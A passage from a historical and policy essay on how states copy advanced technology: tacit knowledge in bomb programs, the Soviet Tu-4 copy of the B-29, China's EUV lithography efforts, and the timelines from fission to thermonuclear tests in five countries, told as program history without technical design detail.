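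On this evidence, lack of tacit knowledge mostly delays programs and seldom stops them. Dennis, who calls it a "show slower," expects a program without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Kemp would agree that there is a delay but dispute its size. For a simple machine with a published description, an average development time of two years leaves little room for a long effort to recover lost skills. For a complicated weapon with new materials, as at Livermore, recovering those skills may be most of the work.

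Tasks also come to require less skill over time. PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, at first worked in a laboratory only if one of its technicians had what colleagues called golden hands. Manufacturers then built the skill into machines, and a newcomer now needs only some training on the laboratory's model. The same happened with cyclotrons, and a factory can now buy a particle accelerator. A similar change in machine tools probably explains why small teams could build centrifuges in the 1970s after the Manhattan Project had failed to make them work. Kemp, quoted in Nextgov, says that the technology for the bomb has stood still while "the indigenous capabilities of states have steadily grown".

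This weakens the case for uninvention. If every bomb designer retired tomorrow, the judgment that takes ten years to acquire would disappear, as MacKenzie and Spinardi say. But the general skills of physicists and machinists would remain, and in most countries they are better than they were in 1945. Rebuilding a modern arsenal might take decades, but people who wanted one crude bomb could start from much the same position as the three physicists at Livermore, with better computers.

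Equipment doesn't remove all need for skill, since somebody has to run it. Iraq was among the most successful buyers of equipment for a nuclear program, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, but its staff still needed time to learn to use it. When Iraq lost the Gulf War, it had not solved all the problems of producing the nuclear material or designing the weapon.

The usual remedy is to send people abroad. Carrigan finds that almost every country with a successful program sent some of its first nuclear scientists to foreign laboratories and then brought them home. In South Africa, her main example, five laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one of them later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of the training was in peaceful nuclear technology, which again suggests that general skills help a great deal. Carrigan also claims that successful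 states almost never recruit foreigners for significant parts of the work. The hundreds of Soviet specialists in China are hard to reconcile with this, though most other cases seem to fit. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would leave for countries that wanted a bomb, but no mass exodus followed.

Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, including the equipment. But Libya lacked trained people and a government able to organize them, and Dennis writes that it is unclear who there could have used the system.

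## What can be learned from taking a finished machine apart?

Khan's stolen centrifuge plans were incomplete and partly wrong. A follower that has a finished machine avoids both problems, because the machine is complete and already works. But taking it apart doesn't reveal why the designers made their choices or how the factories made the parts. In the best-known case, the Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber without help from Boeing, its designer, using a few aircraft that had come down on Soviet territory.

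### Four bombers in the Far East

The B-29 was among the most advanced aircraft of the Second World War, with four engines, a pressurized cabin and remote-controlled guns. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the program cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union asked for 120 B-29s as wartime aid and got none. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed there in the following months, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it, so it interned the crews. It later let them out secretly through Iran but kept the aircraft.

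Soviet pilots began testing the three flyable bombers in January 1945. In June, Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 and put it into production within two years, a deadline that Beria enforced. Tupolev had to drop his own long-range bomber, the "64". He had good reason to fear failure, because the secret police had arrested him in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling a design to the Germans, and he had worked as a prisoner until 1941.

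Tupolev's engineers dismantled one bomber, kept another untouched as a reference, and went on flying a third to collect data and train crews. They took spare parts from a wrecked one. They weighed, measured, photographed and described every piece of the dismantled aircraft and analyzed its material. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, which reports on a 12-year investigation by the Smithsonian's air and space museum, gives totals of about 105,000 parts and 40,000 drawings. Some 900 factories and research institutes worked on reproducing the parts. The design work took the first year, and the factories produced aircraft in the second.

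Stalin wanted an exact copy because changing one part can force changes to the parts around it. Some suppliers wanted to use their own products, but Tupolev refused, partly because Beria might have taken even a harmless change for treason. Exact copying probably saved time too, because a factory with an American altimeter to copy could start at once, while a supplier to a new design often has to wait for other people's decisions.

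The first copy, the Tu-4, left the factory in Kazan in February 1947 and first flew on 19 May. In August, three of them flew over an air show in Moscow. Western observers hoped at first that these were the interned B-29s, but a passenger version of the bomber also flew past, and the Soviets had not interned any American plane of that type.

### Sheet metal, plastics and guns

Copying the bomber still took a good deal of design work, because Soviet mills rolled aluminum in metric thicknesses and could not convert to American ones. For each aluminum part, the engineers had to work out how much strength it needed and then choose a Soviet sheet that was slightly thicker or slightly thinner than the original. Always choosing the thicker sheet would have made the plane too heavy. The finished Tu-4 came within one percent of its target weight. An engineer can measure a panel's thickness in a few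 seconds, but deciding whether a thinner one will do means recalculating loads that Boeing had calculated years before.

The materials were also hard to copy. Soviet laboratories could find out what an American alloy contained, but the factories then had to change their usual methods to make it. The plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially hard because the American chemical industry was well ahead of the Soviet one.

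The guns were probably the hardest part. Large openings for gunners would have let the air out of a pressurized cabin, so the B-29's gunners sat inside and controlled the turrets remotely. General Electric analog computers, which calculated with electrical signals rather than digits, aimed the guns. The computers needed switches and other small parts that Soviet industry had never made. The engineers reproduced the system but replaced the American machine guns with Soviet 23-millimeter cannon.

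The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, had a Soviet engine, the ASh-73TK. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-4 BULL*, this engine kept only some American features, such as the heat-resistant bearings and the turbocompressor, which feeds the engine extra air at altitude. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* reports that its cylinders resembled those of an engine that Soviet factories had built since the late 1930s under license from Wright, the American company that also made the B-29's engines. Soviet engine makers therefore had years of practice with a close relative of the American engine, and that practice helped them more than the sample engine did. Like the B-29's engine, the ASh-73TK tended to catch fire.

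### Twenty-three months

Histories of the B-29 usually date the Army's order for prototypes to August 1940 and the first flight to September 1942. The table lists these dates alongside those of the copy.

| | B-29 | Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | August 1940 | June 1945 |
| First flight | September 1942 | May 1947 |
| In use | June 1944 (first combat raid) | mid-1949 (fully operational) |
| From order to first flight | 25 months | 23 months |
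| From first flight to use | 21 months | about 25 months |

By this comparison, having a complete B-29 to copy saved two months before the first flight and none afterward. The comparison after first flight is less reliable, because the Americans rushed an unfinished aircraft into a war while the Soviets tested theirs in peacetime until 1949. The times to first flight also leave out earlier work on both sides. Boeing had studied large pressurized bombers before the Army's order. Soviet pilots had flown the B-29 for months before Tupolev's project began, and a Soviet defector later claimed that Moscow had partial blueprints as early as 1943.

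As with the atomic bomb, the help was probably valuable even though the development times were similar. The Soviet Union had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s, but it concentrated on smaller aircraft during the war, and its suppliers had never made many of the B-29's parts. Without the sample, the country would presumably have taken much longer than 25 months to produce anything like it.

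The abandoned "64" is the closest thing to evidence of what Tupolev would have built on his own. He planned for it to carry four tons of bombs 6,500 kilometers, while the Tu-4, the copy, could carry three tons 5,400 kilometers. But the "64" was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Stalin preferred an aircraft that he knew would fly, just as Khariton and Kurchatov later preferred an American bomb design that had already worked.

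The gain was a more modern aircraft industry rather than a shorter project. Walter Boyne, a former director of the Smithsonian's air museum, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Tu-4 mattered mainly because it modernized Soviet aviation, from the design bureaus down to the smallest parts suppliers. If he is right, most of the time saved would have been on later aircraft, such as the jet bombers that began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954. He doesn't estimate how much time that was.

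Soviet engineers copied the German V-2 rocket in the same years, with help from people who had worked on the original. They began in occupied Germany, and in October 1946 the Soviet authorities moved a group of German rocket engineers to the Soviet Union. The copy first flew in the autumn of 1948. The German engineers must have answered many questions that Tupolev's staff had to answer for themselves, yet the rocket took at least as long to copy as the bomber. The two machines are too different for this to prove much, but it fits the idea that factories and materials determine how long such copies take.

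### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, include Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that could easily copy foreign weapons, although the Soviet effort seems to have been difficult, since it involved 900 factories and the threat of being sent to Siberia. They argue that modern weapons are so complex that a rising power can no longer do the same.

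In their account, a follower gains from copying only if it can acquire the necessary industry and skills without too much trouble and the leader's know-how spreads quickly. Complexity makes both less likely. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of components. An aircraft with 300 components has about 45,000 pairs that might be incompatible, and one with 30,000 has about 450 million. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

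Fighter software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. The knowledge needed to make an aircraft this complex work is mostly tacit and belongs to large organizations, so a spy who steals the code and drawings still lacks most of it.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two cases. Between 1890 and 1916, Imperial Germany tried to match the British navy and, despite several disadvantages, soon built battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary Dreadnought of 1906. Over a similar span, from 1991 to 2018, China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter and, in their judgment, had not managed it. China had advantages that Germany lacked, including global trade in components and the most extensive use of cyber espionage by any country, so it should have succeeded if copying were still easy.

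China has flown fighters with Russian engines since the 1990s, so its engineers have had plenty of samples to study. Yet the Gillis' *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (*The Diplomat*, 2019) reported that Chinese industry still lagged in turbofans, the type of jet engine that modern fighters use. A copied engine has to be extremely reliable, since even a 0.1 percent chance of failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. An engineer can measure a turbine blade and analyze its metal without learning how the factory cast it, or how to cast thousands more without a flaw. China has since fitted Chinese engines to its own stealth fighter, the J-20, so the delay lasted decades but was not permanent. The article also points out that China had not matched American stealth, although it had studied a downed F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft.

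Robert Farley, a political scientist, accepts much of this in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), but objects to the comparison because the Dreadnought combined existing technologies, while stealth was largely new. He thinks precision-guided weapons, which China has mastered better than stealth, would be a fairer modern counterpart. The German and Chinese cases differ in how new the technology was as well as how complex it was, so comparing them can't show that complexity made the difference. Farley adds that much of the weapons proliferation that worries governments involves cruise and ballistic missiles, which many industrial countries can make.

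Copying may also give a country most of what it wants without matching the leader. *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a report by the American research organization MITRE, credits the absorption of foreign technology with most of the Chinese military's current capabilities, though it also notes that advanced technologies are difficult to copy. The Tu-4 was a generation behind by the time it was fully operational, since jet bombers were on the way. But it dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test in October 1951, and the threat it posed helped persuade the United States and Canada to spend enormous sums on radar stations and interceptors. Gilli and Gilli are probably right that matching the best American fighter is much harder than matching the best British battleship was, but copying can still be a reasonable strategy for a follower that doesn't need to match the best.

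### China's chip-making machines

Machines with similar numbers of parts can differ greatly in how hard they are to copy. The B-29 had about 105,000 parts by the Smithsonian's count, and the Soviet Union copied it in two years. The machines that print the most advanced computer chips have more than 100,000 components, and China has not yet made a chip with a copy of one. Both counts depend on what one calls a part.

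These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects a circuit pattern onto silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML has made them work commercially. Lasers produce the light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the mirrors that focus it take months to make. Positions, temperatures and vibrations must stay within extremely narrow limits, some smaller than an atom. A small error in an EUV machine can ruin the chips, whereas an American bomber could still fly with one slightly thick panel.

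Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and two people with knowledge of the project said the work would have been nearly impossible without them. ASML has, by its own account, never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the team salvaged parts from older ASML equipment and bought others secondhand. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed.

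The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The team had tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, so they built one many times larger. Its optics were also much worse than those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. These details all come from anonymous sources, but they are much more specific than most reports on the subject.

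Six months later, the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected a complete EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a machine could speed up work on individual components and reveal some of ASML's overall design, but would not teach anyone how to make the whole system run reliably.

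Even a perfect copy would need supplies that only a few companies make. For example, the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon come mainly from a small group of Japanese firms, which developed them alongside the machine over many years. Using Chinese chemicals in a Chinese copy would mean repeating much of that work. ASML also keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' factories, and each trains for nearly a year before working alone. One of them predicted a breakdown by feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose.

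Gilli and colleagues conclude that China would do better to invest in a different way of making the light, perhaps with particle accelerators, where ASML has no head start. They suggest that Western governments should encourage China to waste its engineers' time on copying. Investing in an alternative would be the opposite of Stalin's choice in 1945, and it carries the risk he wanted to avoid, since nobody has yet shown that the alternative works in a factory. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage "that commercial EUV now exists."

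That knowledge has not been enough for everyone. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, saying that Nikon and Canon dominated lithography for years and never mastered EUV. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its machines did not make commercial chips until 2019. If the Shenzhen prototype is where ASML was in 2001, the same pace would put commercial Chinese chips in 2043. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, also start from ASML's history and forecast commercial-scale EUV machines in the late 2030s. They consider China's state funding and its chance to learn from ASML's path, but their forecast could easily be off by many years because only one company's success is available to generalize from.

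News from October 2026 does little to narrow the range. An executive of Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the effort, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), on a Russian technology site. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source that it said produced more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need about 500 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company seems to have measured the light where it is brightest, before any mirrors collect it, so the usable power may be lower. ASML's early equipment had about 10 watts of usable light in 2007.

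The start-up's power figure may not represent China's best work, since Reuters did not report the Shenzhen machine's power. The experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within the next decade. They suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and weaken the case for export controls.

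China has got further with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and often a layer of water to sharpen the image. It could legally buy these, and Low and colleagues estimate that it imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024, so its engineers have had samples to study and years of experience running them. In June 2026, Low and colleagues expected Chinese water-layer machines to reach large-scale commercial use only in the mid-2030s. The next month, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making them. The forecast may still hold, because the machines need further testing and remain far behind ASML's. The company reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 45 a year that China had been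 importing.

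## Did each country move faster from its first fission test to its first thermonuclear test?

None of the four countries that followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb had one to take apart. But each had made a fission bomb, so it had plants, some fissile material and a team that had taken one design through to a test. The remaining problem was largely scientific, so outside knowledge should have helped more than it did with the fission bomb. The table gives the time from each country's first fission test to the test or tests most plausibly counted as its first thermonuclear one.

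| Country | First fission test | Thermonuclear test | Interval in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 87 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 12 August 1953 (single-stage) | 47 |
| | | 22 November 1955 (two-stage) | 75 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 15 May 1957 (announced as a hydrogen bomb) | 55 |
| | | 8 November 1957 | 61 |
| | | 28 April 1958 | 67 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 28 December 1966 (reduced power) | 26 |
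| | | 17 June 1967 (full power) | 32 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 102 |

The time from first fission test to first thermonuclear test seems to shrink from one country to the next until France, which took longer than the United States. The length of each interval depends on what counts as a thermonuclear bomb. In a two-stage bomb, a fission bomb sets off a separate thermonuclear part. Single-stage bombs also burn some thermonuclear fuel, but most of their energy still comes from fission. If any use of such fuel counts, *Questions on the British H-Bomb* (Norris, 1992) dates the first American test to May 1951 and the first Soviet one to August 1953. By the same standard, Britain's came in May 1956, when it put a little of the fuel into a fission bomb, China's in May 1966, according to Hui Zhang, and France's in 1966. The intervals are then 70 months for the United States,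 47 for the Soviet Union, 43 for Britain, 19 for China and about 80 for France. If only successful two-stage bombs count, they are 87 months for the United States, 75 for the Soviet Union, 61 or 67 for Britain, 26 for China and 102 for France. Going by each government's own announcement breaks the pattern, because the Soviet Union claimed a thermonuclear bomb after 47 months and Britain after 55.

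The British date is the least certain. The government announced the test of May 1957 as a hydrogen bomb, but Norris doubted that any British test that year had two stages. The physicist Norman Dombey and the defense historian Eric Grove doubted it too, in the London Review of Books, also in 1992. All three chose April 1958 instead, but they had no official yields to work from. Britain has since released figures that put the November 1957 test at 1.8 megatons (the energy of 1.8 million tons of TNT), and that is now the usual date. The earlier tests were partly for show. According to Dombey and Grove, journalists invited to watch the test of 31 May 1957 wrote their accounts beforehand from an officer's briefing, and the device was probably a large fission bomb.

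The order of the rows also affects whether there appears to be a trend. The table lists the countries by the date of their first hydrogen bomb test, which puts France, the slowest, last. If they are listed by first fission test instead, France comes before China, and the intervals to a two-stage test are 87, 75, 61, 102 and 26 months, with no obvious trend.

Two later countries, India and North Korea, claim to have tested hydrogen bombs, and both took longer than the United States even if their claims are true. India tested a fission device in May 1974 and announced a thermonuclear test in May 1998, 288 months later. It held no tests in between, so the interval shows little about how hard the work was. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior official in the 1998 tests, said that the thermonuclear device had fallen far short of its intended power, which India's atomic energy officials denied. North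 Korea first tested a nuclear device in October 2006 and claimed a hydrogen bomb test in January 2016, after 111 months, but the explosion was too small to convince most outside experts. Its test of September 2017, after 131 months, was many times stronger and may have been thermonuclear.

### A wrong design that traveled

The Americans spent much of their 87 months on an idea that could not work. Teller had favored a design called the Super since 1942, and President Truman relied on it when he committed the country to a hydrogen bomb in January 1950. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Bethe wrote that calculations made within months of Truman's decision showed that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". He and the physicist Richard Garwin later said that Los Alamos could have done the decisive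 calculations and measurements earlier. The American time was therefore longer than necessary, and a follower that beat it may have done so without help.

Bethe thought that Teller and Ulam had found the right principle through "a series of accidents". He wrote that the earlier results would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet program had taken a similar course. By 1967 four other countries had arrived at the same principle. Some of them had hints, but simply knowing that someone else's hydrogen bomb has worked gives scientists a reason to keep looking when their first calculations fail, which answers part of Bethe's argument.

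Information leaked from a country that has not yet succeeded can lead followers to pursue designs that fail. Klaus Fuchs attended the Los Alamos conference on the Super in April 1946, so the hydrogen bomb secrets he could give the Soviet Union concerned that failed design. Bethe remarked that the Soviets would have wasted a lot of effort if they had followed them. Other followers may have received the same design. John Ward, a theoretical physicist who joined the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston in 1955, recalled finding a detailed design of the Super in his office on his first day. Dombey and Grove presume that British intelligence had supplied it. Some accounts say that Fuchs, newly released from a British prison, met the Chinese physicist Qian Sanqiang in East Germany in July 1959. Hui Zhang thinks this may have influenced a Chinese model that resembled the Super, which the Chinese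 physicists rejected in 1965.

### The Soviet Union and the American fallout

The Soviet test of August 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons (equivalent to 400,000 tons of TNT), compared with 10.4 megatons for the American test nine months earlier. In *On the Development of the Soviet Two-Stage Hydrogen Bombs (1953-1955)*, which draws on declassified Soviet files, Zhang Zeyu (2026) judges that the Soviet device mattered more as propaganda than as a weapon. The Soviet government then ordered a more powerful version of the same single-stage design.

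On 14 January 1954 the physicist Viktor Davidenko proposed a two-stage bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who led the design work, and Yakov Zeldovich passed the proposal on to Yulii Khariton, but the leadership shelved it. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge, had promised the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, four bombs of about a megaton in 1954, and he thought it was safer to enlarge a design that had already worked. In June Sakharov, Zeldovich and Khariton asked him to pursue both designs. He replied at a meeting in July that scientists could have wild ideas as long as these did not interfere with the main work. Stalin had also chosen a proven design when he had the B-29 copied. But the proven hydrogen bomb design could not be improved enough to be useful.

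The Council of Ministers finally stopped the single-stage work on 17 February 1955. Zhang Zeyu credits the scientists' persistence. The change of leaders probably helped too, since Malenkov had resigned nine days earlier and his ally Malyshev lost the ministry that month. The weapons laboratory put 32 researchers in two departments on the new bomb, while six teams of mathematicians did the calculations, partly on an electronic computer. The laboratory tested the bomb nine months after the decision, and it released 1.7 to 1.9 megatons.

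Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the Soviets got the two-stage idea from the American test of November 1952. An explosion in the open air scatters debris that foreign laboratories can collect and analyze, and the Americans had learned a good deal about the first Soviet atomic bomb this way. Vannevar Bush, who had urged the US government to postpone the 1952 test, testified in 1954 that he was sure it had helped the Soviets. Bethe thought that competent Soviet scientists could have worked out the principle from the debris, and that they would then have needed about three years to build a bomb. But Hirsch and Mathews admit that they don't know whether the Soviets used the debris. The three years the Soviets took are weak evidence that they did, since an independent program could have taken as long.

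Soviet participants have denied learning anything from the fallout of the American test. Sakharov recalls in his memoirs that scientists gathered fresh snow after the test, hoping to find traces, but a chemist poured the sample away before anyone had analyzed it. Zhang Zeyu doesn't discuss fallout, but by his dates Davidenko made his proposal 14 months after the American test. The scientists then spent a year trying to persuade Malyshev, mainly by comparing the weight and power they expected from each design. Evidence that the Americans had used the same principle would have been their best argument, but in Zhang's account they never used it. They could have kept such evidence out of ordinary papers, as Kurchatov had done with the spies' reports, but they probably wouldn't have hidden it from the minister they needed to convince.

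The debris therefore probably taught the Soviet designers little. The American tests of spring 1954, one of which reached 15 megatons, may have helped them simply by showing that a much better design than theirs was possible.

### Britain's two stories

The same American tests helped persuade Britain to build a hydrogen bomb. A small committee of Winston Churchill's cabinet made the decision on 16 June 1954, about a month after the tests ended. Churchill wanted Britain to keep its influence as a world power. British aircraft had collected samples from the clouds of the American tests, in return for American access to British tests in Australia. Norris thinks the samples may have given British scientists early clues, though he allows that the timing of the decision may be a coincidence.

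There are two accounts of how Britain found the principle. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got the idea from debris of the November 1955 Soviet test, since the Americans routinely shared such debris with them. But Ward said he had worked out the principle by himself within six months of arriving at Aldermaston early in 1955. According to Dombey and Grove, William Penney, the laboratory's director, was not pleased with the idea, and Ward went back to the United States. William Cook, who ran the thermonuclear program under Penney, was more sympathetic and had two other physicists continue the work.

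If Ward's memory was right, the idea already existed at Aldermaston when the Soviet bomb went off, and both stories could be true. The debris might have persuaded the laboratory that an idea it had neglected was correct, and Bethe's British colleagues might have remembered the debris as the source of the idea. This is only a guess. Bethe repeated the story almost thirty years after hearing it, and Ward had an interest in the credit. Norris, who had no access to the secret British records, wrote that outsiders did not know which scientists had made the crucial discoveries.

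The laboratory's scientists were also hurrying to finish before an international test ban they expected. Penney and Cook kept a powerful fission bomb in reserve in case the ban came first. After the third test of 1957, Cook told the task force commander, "We haven't got it quite right." The November test followed less than five months later.

### China's search

China began work on the hydrogen bomb almost four years before it tested a fission bomb. Liu Jie, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry, had asked a Soviet adviser how the two kinds of bomb differed. He was dissatisfied with the answers and decided that theoretical work had to start without delay. In December 1960 a small group began work at Qian's institute, separate from the weapons institute to avoid distracting the people building the fission bomb. The physicist Yu Min joined a month later, and the group grew to nearly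 40 people.

The weapons institute started its own search in 1963, under Peng Huanwu. It began with an older Soviet single-stage design, for which some data were missing. Hui Zhang could not establish how China had obtained the design, though the Soviet Union had promised a sample of this kind of bomb in 1957. After about a year, Peng's group concluded that the design could not lead to a hydrogen bomb. Zhang says China built the hydrogen bomb "without foreign help". That may be true of the principle, but Soviet experts had helped to design a Chinese plant for thermonuclear fuel in 1958.

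The physicists then searched every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 for clues. They found only a mention of Edward Teller's "brilliant idea", with no description of it. This suggested that the solution was a new idea rather than a larger version of an old design. The deputy head of the theoretical division drew a similar conclusion from photographs of foreign missiles.

After China's first fission test, Liu told Premier Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years. Zhou answered that five was too many, and Mao thought that even three was too slow. In February 1965 the ministry set a target date of 1968, which Liu said would make China the fastest of the nuclear powers. Over the next five months the physicists rejected every model they tried, including the Soviet one, which they had taken up again although Peng had given up on it. In July the ministry added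 a fallback plan for a large single-stage bomb.

In late September 1965 Yu and more than 50 others went to Shanghai to use a computer. A programmer got a result of three megatons, which excited everyone in the room. She had entered a wrong number, but the mistake helped the physicists see where to look. By the end of October Yu had worked out the two-stage principle, and in early November computer calculations confirmed that it could work. In December Liu Xiyao, a deputy minister, made the two-stage design the main plan and kept the single-stage bomb as a backup. Yu later said that if Liu had hesitated, the Cultural Revolution, which began a few months afterward, would have delayed the program.

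China successfully tested a reduced version of its thermonuclear bomb in December 1966. The full bomb was due on 1 October 1967, but in January Peng speculated that France would test one that year, so the program moved the date up to 1 July. "Being ahead of France" became a slogan that kept a divided staff working together. China sped up because of a false belief, since France had no workable design then.

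### France and the hint from London

In a later first-person account of the program, Pierre Billaud, who directed the French weapons laboratory at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, blames the government for most of the delay. The Defense Ministry, worried about the cost of the war in Algeria and of nuclear bombers, missiles and submarines, refused to fund thermonuclear research. President de Gaulle was in no hurry either. When a colleague suggested in 1962 that 1970 was a long way off for a hydrogen bomb, de Gaulle replied that such things take a lot of time.

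De Gaulle changed his mind in 1965, when he realized that China might test a hydrogen bomb before France. On 10 January 1966 he told Alain Peyrefitte, the minister responsible for atomic matters, that he wanted a test by 1968 at the latest. Few others cared as much. That September, Prime Minister Georges Pompidou asked Peyrefitte, "What does it matter anyway?" and told him France would stop at whatever level it had reached by 1970.

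By 1965 French scientists had many of a follower's advantages. According to Billaud, they knew that hydrogen bombs existed and worked, which fuel others used, and roughly the size, weight and power of the American weapons in Europe, none of which the Americans had known in 1948. They also had powerful American computers. But they did not know how such a bomb worked, and until 1966 few of them had official time to think about it.

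After de Gaulle's order, the laboratory came under pressure. Billaud lost his post in March 1966 after he declined to promise quick results. In his view, the threats and dismissals destroyed the trust that had let people share ideas, but he was one of those dismissed and is not a neutral witness.

Michel Carayol, an engineer in the theory group, found the answer in early April 1967. He wrote it up in a note so short and modest that he did not classify it as secret. Luc Dagens, the head of the group, told Billaud that it must work, but went on with two designs of his own. Billaud doubted the idea and later regretted it. Almost nothing happened for five months. At a meeting at Valduc, in Burgundy, on 4 and 5 September, three devices were scheduled for the summer of 1968, two of Dagens's and one of Carayol's.

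Britain then helped France. The British could tell from the debris of French tests that France was making no progress. Earlier in 1967, at embassy parties in London, Cook had told the French military attaché, André Thoulouze, that France should look for something simpler. On 19 September Thoulouze brought brief technical information from Cook to Paris. Paul Bonnet, a deputy director, saw at once that it matched Carayol's note. Two days later the program switched its tests to Carayol's design, and France tested it successfully on 24 August 1968.

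Cook's information was useful mainly because the French already had Carayol's note. Without the note, Billaud writes, they would have had trouble understanding the message and might have suspected a trick. The note gave them reason to take the source seriously, and the source then confirmed that the note was right. Even so, the French planned a third device in case the British had misled them. Cook's information would not have been enough to invent a hydrogen bomb, but it was enough to choose one of three designs, which in principle takes no more than two yes-or-no answers.

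Billaud thinks the hint saved only one or two months, because Carayol's design had already been scheduled at the September meeting and calculations would soon have revealed the weakness of the other two. His estimate is plausible but may be too low. He also suspects that without the hint the French would first have tested a smaller device to check the principle, and he assumes the larger devices would have been ready to follow. A delay or a disappointing result could have pushed the larger tests past 1968. Carayol's idea had already been neglected for five months, and Billaud has reason to stress what the French did by themselves. He believes Cook acted with his government's approval, because Britain wanted de Gaulle to stop blocking its entry to the European Common Market.

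### Why China was fast and France slow

Proof that a thermonuclear bomb worked can't explain the differences among the later countries, because Britain, China and France all had that proof before their first fission tests or within weeks afterward. Leaks don't explain the differences either, since China seems to have had the least useful information and was the fastest. France was the slowest even though a former head of the British program gave it a confirmation, but that came only in the last year. Leaks may have saved Britain more time, if Bethe's story is right.

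Computers probably helped every country after the United States, but they don't explain the order either. France used an IBM Stretch, one of the most powerful machines of its day. China's computer in Shanghai was so unreliable that physicists checked its results by hand, and Dombey and Grove report that Britain's Aldermaston had hardly any computers.

Overlapping work explains much of China's short interval. China's theory group began in December 1960, 72 months before the test of December 1966. This is close to the Soviet 75 months and longer than the British 61. After physicists submitted the design of China's fission bomb, the bomb had to wait for the plants needed to make it, and part of the theoretical division moved to the hydrogen bomb in the meantime. The wait put more of the hydrogen bomb work before the fission test, which makes the interval between the two tests look shorter.

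Political priority explains most of the rest. The next table shows when each government ordered a hydrogen bomb or set a deadline for one, when its scientists had the two-stage idea, and how many months passed from each date to the first successful two-stage test. For Britain, the table uses the November 1957 test.

| Country | Order or deadline | Two-stage idea | Months from order to test | Months from idea to test |
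|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 January 1950 | Early 1951 | 33 | 22 |
| Soviet Union | 20 November 1953 | 14 January 1954 | 24 | 22 |
| Britain | 16 June 1954 | Mid-1955, by Ward's account | 41 | About 28 |
| China | 3 February 1965 | 29 October 1965 | 23 | 14 |
| France | 10 January 1966 | Early April 1967 | 31 | 17 |

The longest time from first fission test to two-stage bomb was almost four times the shortest. Measured from the order to build a thermonuclear bomb, the longest time was less than twice the shortest, and France was slightly faster than the United States. About 71 of France's 102 months passed before de Gaulle set his deadline. The order dates are open to argument, as they were for the fission programs. China's physicists had been working for four years before their deadline was set, and the Soviet order of 1953 was for a larger single-stage bomb.

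An order could also direct money and people to the wrong design. Truman's order did this for about a year, and Malyshev's for more than a year. France needed 15 months after de Gaulle's order to find the right idea and another five months to act on it.

The Soviet Union tested a two-stage device nine months after those in charge agreed on the design, France after eleven months and China after a little over a year. Building and testing took this long even though all three countries already had the plants and a team that had made a fission bomb. A hint or an outside proof could shorten only the earlier stage, when these countries lost time finding the idea or persuading somebody to back it.

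## Do later followers usually need less time?

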